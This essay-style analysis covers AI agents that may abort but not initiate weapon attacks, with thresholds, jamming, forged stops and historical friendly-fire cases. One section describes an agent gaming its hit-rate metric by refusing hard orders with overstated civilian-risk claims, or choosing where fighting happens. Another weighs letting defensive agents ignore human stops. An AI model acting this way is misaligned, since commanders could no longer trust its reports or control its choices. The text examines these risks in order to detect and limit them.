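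Keeping the abort triggers secret helps only a little. The law of war is public, so everyone knows that attackers must spare ambulances. An army can hide details, such as how close a bus must be to trigger an abort, but the enemy can learn these by watching drones turn away or by capturing one. The army should not hide the triggers from its own commanders, who have to accept the limits before launch. Secrecy is most useful for the novelty test, because an enemy who knew which patterns the agent would not recognize could paint them on every truck to make it abort.

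### One fault that grounds the whole fleet

Suppose the army sends three drones after the radar and each wrongly aborts 6 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three abort about once in 4,600 missions. A shared fault, such as a map update that places the whole valley inside a town, might also make every drone abort on 1 mission in 1,000. Each drone's abort rate would rise only from 6 to 6.1 percent, but all three would abort about once in 820 missions. Tests on single drones would hardly detect the difference.

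Using different software in different drones limits the damage from a programming fault, though the army would have to test each version separately. It doesn't help when every version uses the same bad map or ought to avoid the same bus. Independently built models may also share errors, as Kim and colleagues found for language models. Updating a tenth of the fleet first is cheaper and catches many of the same faults. The army should also keep a few weapons that a person aims directly.

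A sudden rise in aborts can be a warning sign. If each drone independently aborts 6 percent of the time, the chance that at least five of the first six abort is about 1 in 230,000, so if that happens, the aborts almost certainly share a cause. That cause may still be a good reason to abort, such as a column of refugees on the road. The commander should identify the cause before restoring the old software. Restoring it should require two people and a report to the lawyers, because an older version might lack the check that stopped the attacks.

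### An agent that chooses which orders to refuse

An agent that can only abort can still influence a war. If it keeps finding reasons to abort attacks in the north of a valley, the commander will eventually order attacks in the south. The agent would then have chosen where the fighting took place, even though a human approved every attack.

An agent could learn to misuse its power to refuse without scheming. Suppose the army pays the manufacturer according to the drone's hit rate, and of 100 orders, 60 are easy attacks that hit 95 percent of the time and 40 are hard ones that hit 60 percent of the time. Accepting every order gives a hit rate of 81 percent. An agent that learned to refuse the hard ones by overstating the risk to civilians would raise its hit rate to 95 percent. A more capable agent with its own view of how the war should end could do the same deliberately. The regional pattern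 that Li and colleagues found shows that refusals can also favour some conflicts over others without anyone planning it.

Logging makes this easier to detect. A recorder that the agent can't edit should store the sensor data, the estimated probability and the limit behind every decision, including decisions to attack. Analysts can then compare refusal rates for similar orders, but this is slow. If the agent refused 6 percent of orders in the south and 12 percent in the north, analysts would need about 200 orders from each area to be reasonably sure that the difference was not due to chance.

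That comparison would miss an agent that refused only a few decisive orders. Analysts could catch some of these cases by replaying a recorded scene with a different location or different friendly forces and checking whether the agent still refused. The army can also withhold information the agent doesn't need, such as the campaign plan when the agent is judging whether a truck carries a military radar.

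Someone other than the operator who gave the order should review each refusal. In the 1,000-attack example, the agent refuses about 59 attacks that the operator approved, so at ten minutes each the reviews would take about ten hours. About 54 of those refusals would be wrong. Reviewers might therefore conclude that the agent is faulty, or stop looking carefully. But with L = 99V, an agent that is wrong in 12 out of 13 refusals is still well worth having. The army should explain this to reviewers in advance and judge the agent by how many wrongful attacks it prevents for each proper one it blocks.

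## Planning for late, lost and forged stops and for unsafe aborts

The abort-only rule applies only to stops that reach the drone. If a jammer blocks the operator's stop signal, the drone can hit a bus without breaking the rule. The designer has to decide what the drone does when it receives no signal, and how it distinguishes a real stop from a forged one. Even when a stop arrives in time, the weapon is still in the air and has to come down somewhere.

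### Two ways to read silence

When the link drops, the agent can continue on its last order or treat the silence as a stop. Suppose an army orders 200 attacks, its operators would stop 5 of them, and the link is down 30 percent of the time. If the drones continue, they carry out some attacks that an operator would have stopped:

unwanted attacks carried out = 5 × 0.30 = 1.5

If they treat silence as a stop, they carry out none of these, but they also drop some of the other 195:

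proper attacks lost = 195 × 0.30 = 58.5

That is 39 proper attacks lost for each unwanted one prevented. The 30 percent cancels out of this ratio, so a worse link increases both numbers without changing which choice is better. If one unwanted attack outweighs 99 proper ones, as in the threshold example, the weapon should treat silence as a stop. If half of the operators' stops are mistaken, which is roughly the share in the example of 1,000 attacks, the ratio doubles to about 79 and the choice is closer.

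An enemy puts jammers next to things worth protecting, so real outages aren't random. If many of those things are in towns, operators may most often want to stop attacks in the places where jamming prevents them from doing so. If four of the five unwanted attacks are among the 60 without a link, the ratio drops to 14.

A third option depends on what the operator had already done. Suppose in 40 of the 60 outages, the link fails after the operator has looked at the picture and approved the target. Those 40 will include few of the unwanted attacks, say 0.3 of the 1.5.

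| When the link drops, the drone | Unwanted attacks carried out | Proper attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Continues on its last order | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stops | 0 | 58.5 |
| Continues only if the operator had approved this target | 0.3 | 18.8 |

The last row suits the drone in the valley, whose permission to attack covers one named target for 60 seconds. If the link fails before a dive, the drone circles or flies back to where it last had a signal. If the link fails during a dive, the drone may finish the attack while the permission lasts, but it should break off if it has plenty of fuel. Breaking off in all 40 cases would lose 132 proper attacks for each unwanted one prevented. If later passes recovered four in five of those lost attacks, the loss would fall to about 26 for each unwanted attack prevented.

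The specification also has to define when the link counts as lost. Suppose the operator's console sends a signal twice a second and each signal has an independent 10 percent chance of getting lost. A ten-second dive includes 20 signals, so a drone that aborted after one missing signal would abort 88 percent of its dives. If it waited for four missing signals in a row, it would abort only about 1 in 650, but it would take up to two seconds to detect a real outage.

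### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine suggests that 30 percent can be far too low. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that drones that steer themselves to the target succeed about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that need constant manual control and a stable link. Jamming explains only part of the difference, since self-steering drones also require less operator skill. But a drone that aborted whenever it lost contact would lose much of this gain.

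The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both built drones that continue an attack if jamming cuts the link to the operator. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described work on drones that memorise an image of the target and home in on it when the link is lost. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that its forces use more than 70 AI systems of various kinds, and it wants such technology on every front-line drone. The ministry stresses that a human makes the final decision to attack. However, jamming can cut the operator off after the drone has locked on, so the human may be unable to stop an attack they have ordered.

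*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a 2026 trial in which each drone had to detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting it in at least two of three attempts. A drone that couldn't break off on command could have met that standard. At an assumed 20 metres per second, a drone takes 25 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, which is long enough for a bus to arrive near the target.

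Russia responded to Ukrainian strikes on its supply routes by deploying more jammers, but Euromaidan Press (2026) points out that a jammer works only against a drone that needs a radio link to its operator. By July 2026, according to RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), Russian jamming had not kept pace with AI guidance. Russia has its own AI-guided drone, the V2U, which Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes as striking without human intervention. If an army's drones treat silence as a stop, its enemy can stop them by jamming, but the army can't stop the enemy's autonomous drones the same way, and few armies will accept that disadvantage for long.

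Continuing alone is also dangerous. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites the analyst Rob Lee, who says automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians. The drone may also miscalculate its position. Konyk's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports that Russian electronic warfare can jam or falsify satellite navigation more than 50 kilometres behind the front. Without a reliable position, the drone can't check whether the truck is inside an excluded town. It should finish an attack without a link only if a second method, such as matching the ground below to a stored map, confirms its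 position.

Sometimes the best choice is not to field the weapon. The American LOCAAS could search an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any that matched its target library. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, says Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high. A data link would have let the weapon request an operator's help but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities, so the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS.

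### Why a stop is worth forging

A stop that needs only one press and overrides everything else protects the people on the bus, but it is also the most useful message for an enemy to fake, because it works without the agent's agreement, which a forged go would still need. A forged stop sent to the whole fleet could ground every drone at once.

CNAS lists hacking and spoofing among the possible causes of unintended engagements, and Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) calls for proof of strong safeguards against hacking. Both focus mainly on attacks that shouldn't happen. A forged stop instead prevents an attack that was meant to happen, so a weapon could pass a security review that covers only wrongful attacks and still be easy to switch off.

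The usual remedy for forged stops is authentication, in which each message carries a code that only someone with a secret key could have produced. A computer can check this code in milliseconds, so the serious delays come from steps that people perform. If the operator had to type a password that took two seconds, the last useful moment to react in the valley would move from four seconds before impact to six. It is better for operators to identify themselves at the start of a shift and for the console to add the code to each press. However, anyone who captures a working console can then send valid stops until the army cancels its key.

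Authentication will also reject some real stops, for instance because of interference or an expired key. Sending several copies helps against interference, but an expired key makes every copy fail. The drone should therefore report whether it accepted a stop, so that the operator or the engineer can try again from another console.

The drone could obey stops that fail the check, in case they are real. Suppose humans send five real stops in 200 attacks and the check wrongly rejects 1 percent of them. Obeying rejected stops then prevents 0.05 unwanted attacks. If one unwanted attack is as bad as losing 99 proper ones, that benefit would justify losing about five proper attacks. The drone should therefore ignore rejected stops once the enemy sends more than about five fakes per 200 attacks. An enemy with a transmitter could easily send that many.

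The enemy might also record a real stop in one attack and replay it in a later one, and the recording would carry a valid code. The drone should ignore an old stop only if the commander has issued an order lifting that particular stop. Replaying a lifted stop then has no effect. If the drone discarded every stop with an old number, it would also discard real stops that arrive late.

Different commands should have different checks. The check on a stop for one drone should be the fastest, since a mistake there usually loses only one attack. A fleet stop can require a separate key that fewer people hold. The check on an order to lift a stop can take longer still, because the drone is safe while it waits. These checks don't help if the drone treats silence as a stop, because an enemy can then stop it with a jammer, without breaking any code.

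### What an abort does to the weapon

Aborting is safest before launch. British Tornado crews over Libya withheld their weapons after new information showed civilians in the target area, according to Defence IQ's *MoD statement on Operation Ellamy*. After launch, the options depend on the weapon.

| Form of abort | Where it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Turn away and loiter | Drones with fuel left | Enemy fire, or running out of fuel over people |
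| Return or land | Drones with somewhere safe to land | A live warhead near friendly troops, or capture by the enemy |
| Self-destruct | Weapons with a destruct charge | Falling debris |
| Divert to empty ground | Weapons that someone can still steer | People at the new point of impact |

Some aircraft already choose among these without a human. Technology and Society describes how the Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses its link. Landing is a much easier choice for the Global Hawk because it has no warhead.

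In an American test in June 2017, an SM-3 interceptor destroyed itself because a sailor had mistakenly marked the incoming target as friendly, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. Authentication would not have helped, because the sailor was authorized to give the command.

Pilots call diverting a weapon in flight a "shift cold". American forces and their partners have used it in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, according to an article on the legal website Just Security. The operator moves the laser that guides the missile, and the missile follows it to another spot. A bomb that flies to stored satellite coordinates usually can't do this. The operator also needs clear live video and a better place to send the weapon. A 2,000-pound bomb has to be diverted much further than a small missile to spare the same people.

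Flight times range from under 30 seconds to over a minute. In an attack that U.S. Air Forces Central describes, a Hellfire missile took 25 seconds to reach a vehicle. Suppose such a missile needs 8 seconds to reach a safe spot, and the video, the operator's reaction and the command take a total of 2 seconds. The operator can then save only people who appear in the first 15 seconds. As in the valley, an agent on board could gain nearly 2 seconds, but it would still need the same 8 seconds to steer. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* (Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand) describes a strike in Kabul in August 2021. The CIA's warning that civilians were probably present came only seconds before a Hellfire hit a car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. By then, it was probably too late for a human or a machine to abort.

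According to American doctrine quoted in Just Security, aborting after launch is "a procedure of last resort", and planners should not present it as a way to reduce civilian harm. Buyers of abort-only weapons should take this seriously, because a commander who trusts the weapon to abort might approve an attack on a busier road than before. The additional deaths could then cancel out the lives saved by aborting.

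An abort that might hurt people also changes the threshold. Earlier, aborting was worth 0. If it causes an expected harm of D at the new point of impact, the agent should abort when

p > (V + D) / (V + L)

With L = 99V, a harm of D = 9V raises the threshold from 1 to 10 percent. A Just Security article similarly argues that a diversion continues the original attack, and that the law therefore weighs the expected harm at the new spot against the reason for diverting.

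An operator's stop is harder to plan for, because the agent isn't supposed to weigh it. Suppose it arrives when the drone can only miss the truck by crashing into a crowded market. Letting the agent continue would break the rule and give it an excuse to ignore other stops by claiming that it had nowhere safe to go. It would be better to prevent this by having the agent show the operator, before each dive, an empty diversion point and the last moment at which the drone can reach it. That moment is the point of no return for both of them. If there is no such place, the drone doesn't dive. People can still walk into the diversion area during the dive, which is one more reason to prefer drones that can climb away.

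### When holding fire can kill

A drone that aborts an attack on a parked truck usually leaves everyone as safe as before, but a ship that holds fire against an incoming missile may lose its crew. The American Patriot and Aegis air defences therefore have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators, though CNAS notes that people can override these modes. Technology and Society adds that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act.

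Suppose that shooting down a real missile saves 30 lives on average. If the object might instead be a friendly jet with two people aboard, counting lives alone gives an abort threshold of 30/32, or 94 percent. If it might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, like the Iranian flight that the American cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988, the threshold is 30/320, or about 9 percent. The fixed ceiling on the threshold should still apply, since a ship shouldn't fire at something that is probably friendly. But the agent needs much stronger grounds to hold fire here than in the valley.

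A defensive agent's authority to abort should therefore be narrower. The drone in the valley aborts if it sees something unlike its training data, but a defensive agent that did this would let through the first missile of a new type. It should abort only on positive evidence that the object is friendly or civilian, such as an identification signal together with a matching speed and course. The speed and course matter because an enemy can imitate a signal more easily than it can make a missile fly like an airliner. The agent also has to proceed when the operator doesn't respond, at least against fast objects heading for the ship, because otherwise a distracted operator could lose the ship.

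Slower threats leave time for ordinary human approval. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the work of destroying Russian Shahed drones, but the operator still selects the target and orders the strike.

The human stop is a harder case. With the same numbers, obeying a stop that might protect a friendly jet saves lives on average only if the operator is right at least 94 percent of the time. If a second defence would catch four in five of the missiles that the first let through, that threshold falls to 75 percent. The sailor's mistake in 2017 wasted a test, but in a real attack it could have let a warhead through. These thresholds are the best argument for letting a defensive agent ignore a stop.

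But the earlier argument about overconfidence applies too, because an agent that has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile would override the stop that could save the jet. Operators on a ship also share the danger, so they have little reason to send a stop lightly. They may also know which aircraft are returning.

People in air defence need a way to correct a bad decision. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter and narrowly missed another. Investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but by the time commanders saw what was about to happen, it was too late to use it, Seck writes in *Five minutes of chaos*.

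An absolute stop is therefore defensible even on a ship under missile attack, but it should cover only one object, and the person who sent it should be able to lift it at once. A stop like the one in the valley, which covers every attack until the commander lifts it, would leave the crew exposed to every other missile in the raid. Because the operator is on the same ship as the launcher, the stop can travel by cable until the interceptor leaves, which makes it much harder to jam or forge.

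The exception also needs a strict boundary, because armies can describe many attacks as defensive. The crew in the U.S. Air Forces Central account fired at a vehicle about a minute from friendly troops, and the explosives inside produced a blast radius of 400 metres. Holding fire could have killed those troops. The military also believed that the car in Kabul was an imminent threat, but it was wrong. The agent's authority to abort should therefore be narrowed only for threats that sensors can measure directly, such as a missile's speed and course. For a car suspected of carrying a bomb, the agent should keep its full power to abort.

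## Checking the rule against recorded engagements and operator behaviour

Most of the error rates so far have been invented, so this section applies the rule to real engagements that went wrong. Four have usable public records. The American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft in 2003, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American jets in 2024, and American missiles hit the school in Minab in 2026. None of these weapons had an agent with the authority to refuse, so any claim about what such an agent would have done is a judgment.

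### A crew that misread a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the Vincennes. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and one of its guns had jammed. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

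The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes.

| | What crew members reported or remembered | What the ship recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only the type of code that airliners use |
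| Altitude 15 nautical miles away | 7,700 feet, according to one controller | 11,000 feet |
| Altitude at missile launch | 6,000 to 10,000 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Speed around launch | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Vertical movement | Descending | Climbing throughout |

Some of these errors may have arisen after the missile hit. One crew member's figure of 7,800 feet matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after impact, when the plane was falling.

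The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept monitoring the area near the airport while the airliner flew on, so it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague later began calling out that the aircraft was descending. As an explanation, Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit the evidence to what they expect. The captain's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the false reports without checking them.

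Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much this mattered. General Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that altitude alone settled the decision. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had not answered repeated warnings.

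An agent reading the ship's own data would probably have had grounds to abort. Fogarty came close to this judgment when he wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. The recorded data also met the narrow standard suggested earlier for defensive weapons, which requires an identification signal and a matching speed and course. Crowe objected that an attacker could hide in an air corridor and send a civilian code. But with 290 people at risk, the earlier arithmetic justified aborting if the chance that the aircraft was an airliner exceeded about 9 percent, and the actual chance was surely higher.

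However, the agent would have had to disregard the crew's entry in the combat system, which labelled the aircraft an F-14. An agent that accepted the label as fact would have repeated their mistake.

Under the rule, the crew would still have believed they were under attack. If the missile system would not fire, they might have turned to the ship's guns. In my judgment, a short explanation such as "climbing, civilian code" could have helped as much as the abort itself.

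The rule also would not have let everyone with doubts stop the engagement, because it helps only people whom the designer has given a way to send a stop. One officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere.

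### A machine that mistook aircraft for missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew, and the original mistake was the system's. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that misclassification was involved, with the system taking friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars).

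The Patriot's operators had little time or preparation to correct it. Its procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that tactical control officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

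The Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their targets were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken attacks also amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. That low rate may have made trusting the software seem reasonable, but an operator who knew only that rate would have had far too much confidence in each alert.

I think an abort-only agent built on the Patriot's own classification would have changed nothing, because the agent itself would have made the mistake and had no reason to abort. Even an 18 percent chance of a friendly jet is well below the 94 percent threshold calculated earlier for a jet with two people aboard, so the agent would have needed specific evidence about the aircraft.

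A separate checking program might not have found that evidence either. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, Central Command blamed the loss of a British Tornado on its faulty identification transponder. A program that checked for a friendly signal would not have received one. This is a serious weakness in the narrow standard that would probably have saved the Iranian airliner. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would give an agent something other than a transponder to check.

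The rule would also have left the human stop unchanged, since people could already override the automatic mode, but the crews had learned not to do so. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new displays and training. It also noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many earlier exercises and that nobody had fixed it.

### A cease-fire that took almost five minutes

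In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, when it fired at two of the carrier's jets as they returned. The cruiser's crew didn't know that they had faulty equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that they had identified the jet they hit as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two aircrew ejected just in time. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to its pilot.

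The ship's identification system had failed repeatedly, and so had the data link that shared the positions of friendly aircraft. A new shift had just taken over and did not know about the identification fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems.

The machine's data was poor, but other data was available, and the Navy's investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. Seck writes that in the same minute the firing began, a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the ship had reported a missile.

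An agent that relied only on the ship's identification system would probably have made the same error as the crew, but one that also checked the carrier's landing schedule and the wider group's tracks would probably have had grounds to abort. These judgments are weaker than those for the Vincennes because the Navy redacted much of the report. An agent could more easily have noticed that the identification system was failing and told the new shift, which would have required no authority over the weapon.

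The human stop also failed. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute. Other cease-fire calls were ignored or unheard, according to The War Zone. I think a stop that reached the ship between the two launches would have prevented the second, but the public timeline doesn't show whether anyone knew enough in time to send it.

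A binding stop does little good if people hesitate to send it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser among the causes. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that crew members at several levels missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology. A stop button that anyone on a short list could press without giving a reason might have made objecting easier, but only for someone who already had doubts.

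### A target that nobody rechecked

The Pentagon had not released its investigation of the Minab strike by late September 2026, so most of what is known comes from anonymous officials. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since.

The main error was in the data. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. According to Stewart and Zengerle (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. But Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the school as formerly part of a military compound, later walled off and operated openly.

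Time pressure and staff cuts may have made the error harder to catch. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order to strike so many had left less time to finalise targets. Staff used the Maven targeting system to do in minutes much of the work that once took hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site.

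An agent would probably have had grounds to refuse if it had compared the target list with recent satellite images, which showed new construction dating back nearly a decade, but not if it had checked only the list. This assumes that the agent could recognise what the changes meant and that it ran before launch, since finding a school in the last seconds of a cruise missile's flight would be far harder.

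With 1,000 targets in a day and the error rate from the earlier example, the agent would have made dozens of mistaken refusals, and a correct one could have got lost among them. The two people allowed to correct the fact behind that refusal might have trusted the official list over the agent's reading of a photograph if they were in a hurry. A correction should therefore require newer evidence than what caused the refusal.

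### What these cases leave out

All four cases are wrongful engagements, so they make a power to abort look better than it is. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired at the jet. An agent that is slow to fire would not have helped the Stark's crew. Fogarty's investigation lists the Stark among the influences on the captain of the Vincennes.

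The Patriots' successes matter for the same reason. An agent that wrongly aborted 6 percent of proper engagements, as in the example of 1,000 attacks, would have had a 43 percent chance of blocking at least one of the nine engagements against real missiles (1 − 0.94⁹). Another battery might have intercepted that missile, or the missile might have hit a barracks.

### How people behave beside a machine

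In all four cases, people trusted that a machine or a colleague had done the checking. Experiments suggest that this is normal, although few of them involved soldiers and none involved a real weapon.

The newest study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), examined teams of AI agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams acted less safely than single agents, in large part because of diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming a safety lead did. The study can't show how a human operator will behave, but it is a warning for anyone who plans to build the weapon's agent from several programs that check one another.

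*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) is probably the study of human operators that comes closest to testing the abort-only rule. Across two experiments, 558 participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, identified a target and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. An agent that displays "no objection" before the operator has decided could therefore lead the operator to abandon a justified stop.

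In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people look for defects on circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups inspected almost the whole surface of the boards and rated their own effort as high, so the people who had relaxed apparently didn't notice that they had.

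Experience only partly protects people against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 percent correctly.

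Older experiments help explain why people miss things when they have a backup. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer that was supposed to flag important events. Students with the computer noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it noticed 97 percent of the same events. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), 24 participants caught 82 percent of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 percent when it stayed constant, so an agent that performs steadily for months may be the hardest kind to supervise.

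False alarms cause the opposite problem. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were genuine. In the example of 1,000 attacks, 12 out of 13 refusals of approved attacks are mistaken, so operators who responded to refusals as these students responded to alarms would take only about 8 percent of them seriously.

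Under the abort-only rule, operators couldn't overrule a weapon's decision to abort, but they could send a different weapon or press for software settings that make aborts rare. Organisations sometimes switch off warnings that annoy people. In 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill in Guam, killing 228 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that American aviation officials had disabled much of the airport's low-altitude warning system to reduce false alarms.

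### If the operator relaxes

In the example of 1,000 attacks, the operator approved 10 percent of the 50 wrongful ones. Suppose the agent's presence raises this to 20 percent. The doubling is an assumption, but Cymek and colleagues found roughly the same increase with circuit boards.

| Wrongful attacks carried out | Attentive operator (10 percent) | Relaxed operator (20 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 5 | 10 |
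| Both must approve, independent errors | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both must approve, agent misses 60 percent of the operator's mistakes | 3 | 6 |

With independent errors, the relaxed operator doubles the number of wrongful attacks, but the army is still much better off than with an attentive operator alone. With the shared error, adding the safeguard would leave the army worse off, with 6 wrongful attacks instead of 5.

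The figure of 6 assumes that the agent approves a larger share of wrongful attacks than it did in tests. At its tested rate of 8 percent, it would approve only 4 out of 50, so no more than 4 could go ahead even if the operator approved everything. For 6 to go ahead, the agent would have to approve at least 12 percent, which could happen if it performs worse in the field, for example because its target list is out of date. The worst combination is a relaxed operator and an agent whose test results no longer hold, because a relaxed operator is also less likely to notice the problem.

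Relaxation can also look like an improvement. If the relaxed operator rejects 2 percent of the proper attacks instead of 5 percent, and errors are independent, the army loses about 75 proper attacks instead of 102. Commanders would see more completed missions and fewer arguments over stops, while the additional wrongful attacks might not come to light for months.

### Signs to watch for in the field

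A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a fall in stops as good news without checking what the operators are missing. The most direct check is to add recorded scenes containing known wrongful targets to the operators' simulator shifts, without telling them which ones. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent in approvals of wrongful targets takes about 200 such scenes before the agent is introduced and another 200 afterwards. Some scenes should contain errors that the agent also misses, since only the operator can catch those.

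Viewing time is a weaker measure, because the people who missed defects on the circuit boards had looked at nearly everything. Approvals within a second of the picture appearing are an obvious warning, but asking operators right after an approval what they saw near the target is more informative.

Other signs come from the four cases:

| Warning sign | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Crew reports drift away from the sensor data, as on the Vincennes | Compare voice recordings with the recorded altitude, speed and identification |
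| Operators never disagree with the software, as their training taught Patriot crews | Feed false classifications into exercises and count how many the crews reject |
| A new shift doesn't know about a fault, as on the Gettysburg | Ask each incoming operator which systems are unreliable, and compare the answers with the maintenance log |
| Cease-fire calls don't become stop orders, also on the Gettysburg | Make unannounced calls during drills and time how long the weapon takes to receive a stop |
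| Old data passes through several approvals, as before Minab | Record the date of the newest independent evidence behind each target |

The reviewer should also follow what happens to refused targets. If a crew keeps resubmitting them with a redrawn map, or attacks them an hour later with a weapon that can't refuse, the crew no longer trusts the agent's refusals. The crew may be right, because a dirty lens or an outdated map can make the agent refuse wrongly. The reviewer should look at a sample of the refused targets before deciding whether to retrain the crew or repair the agent.
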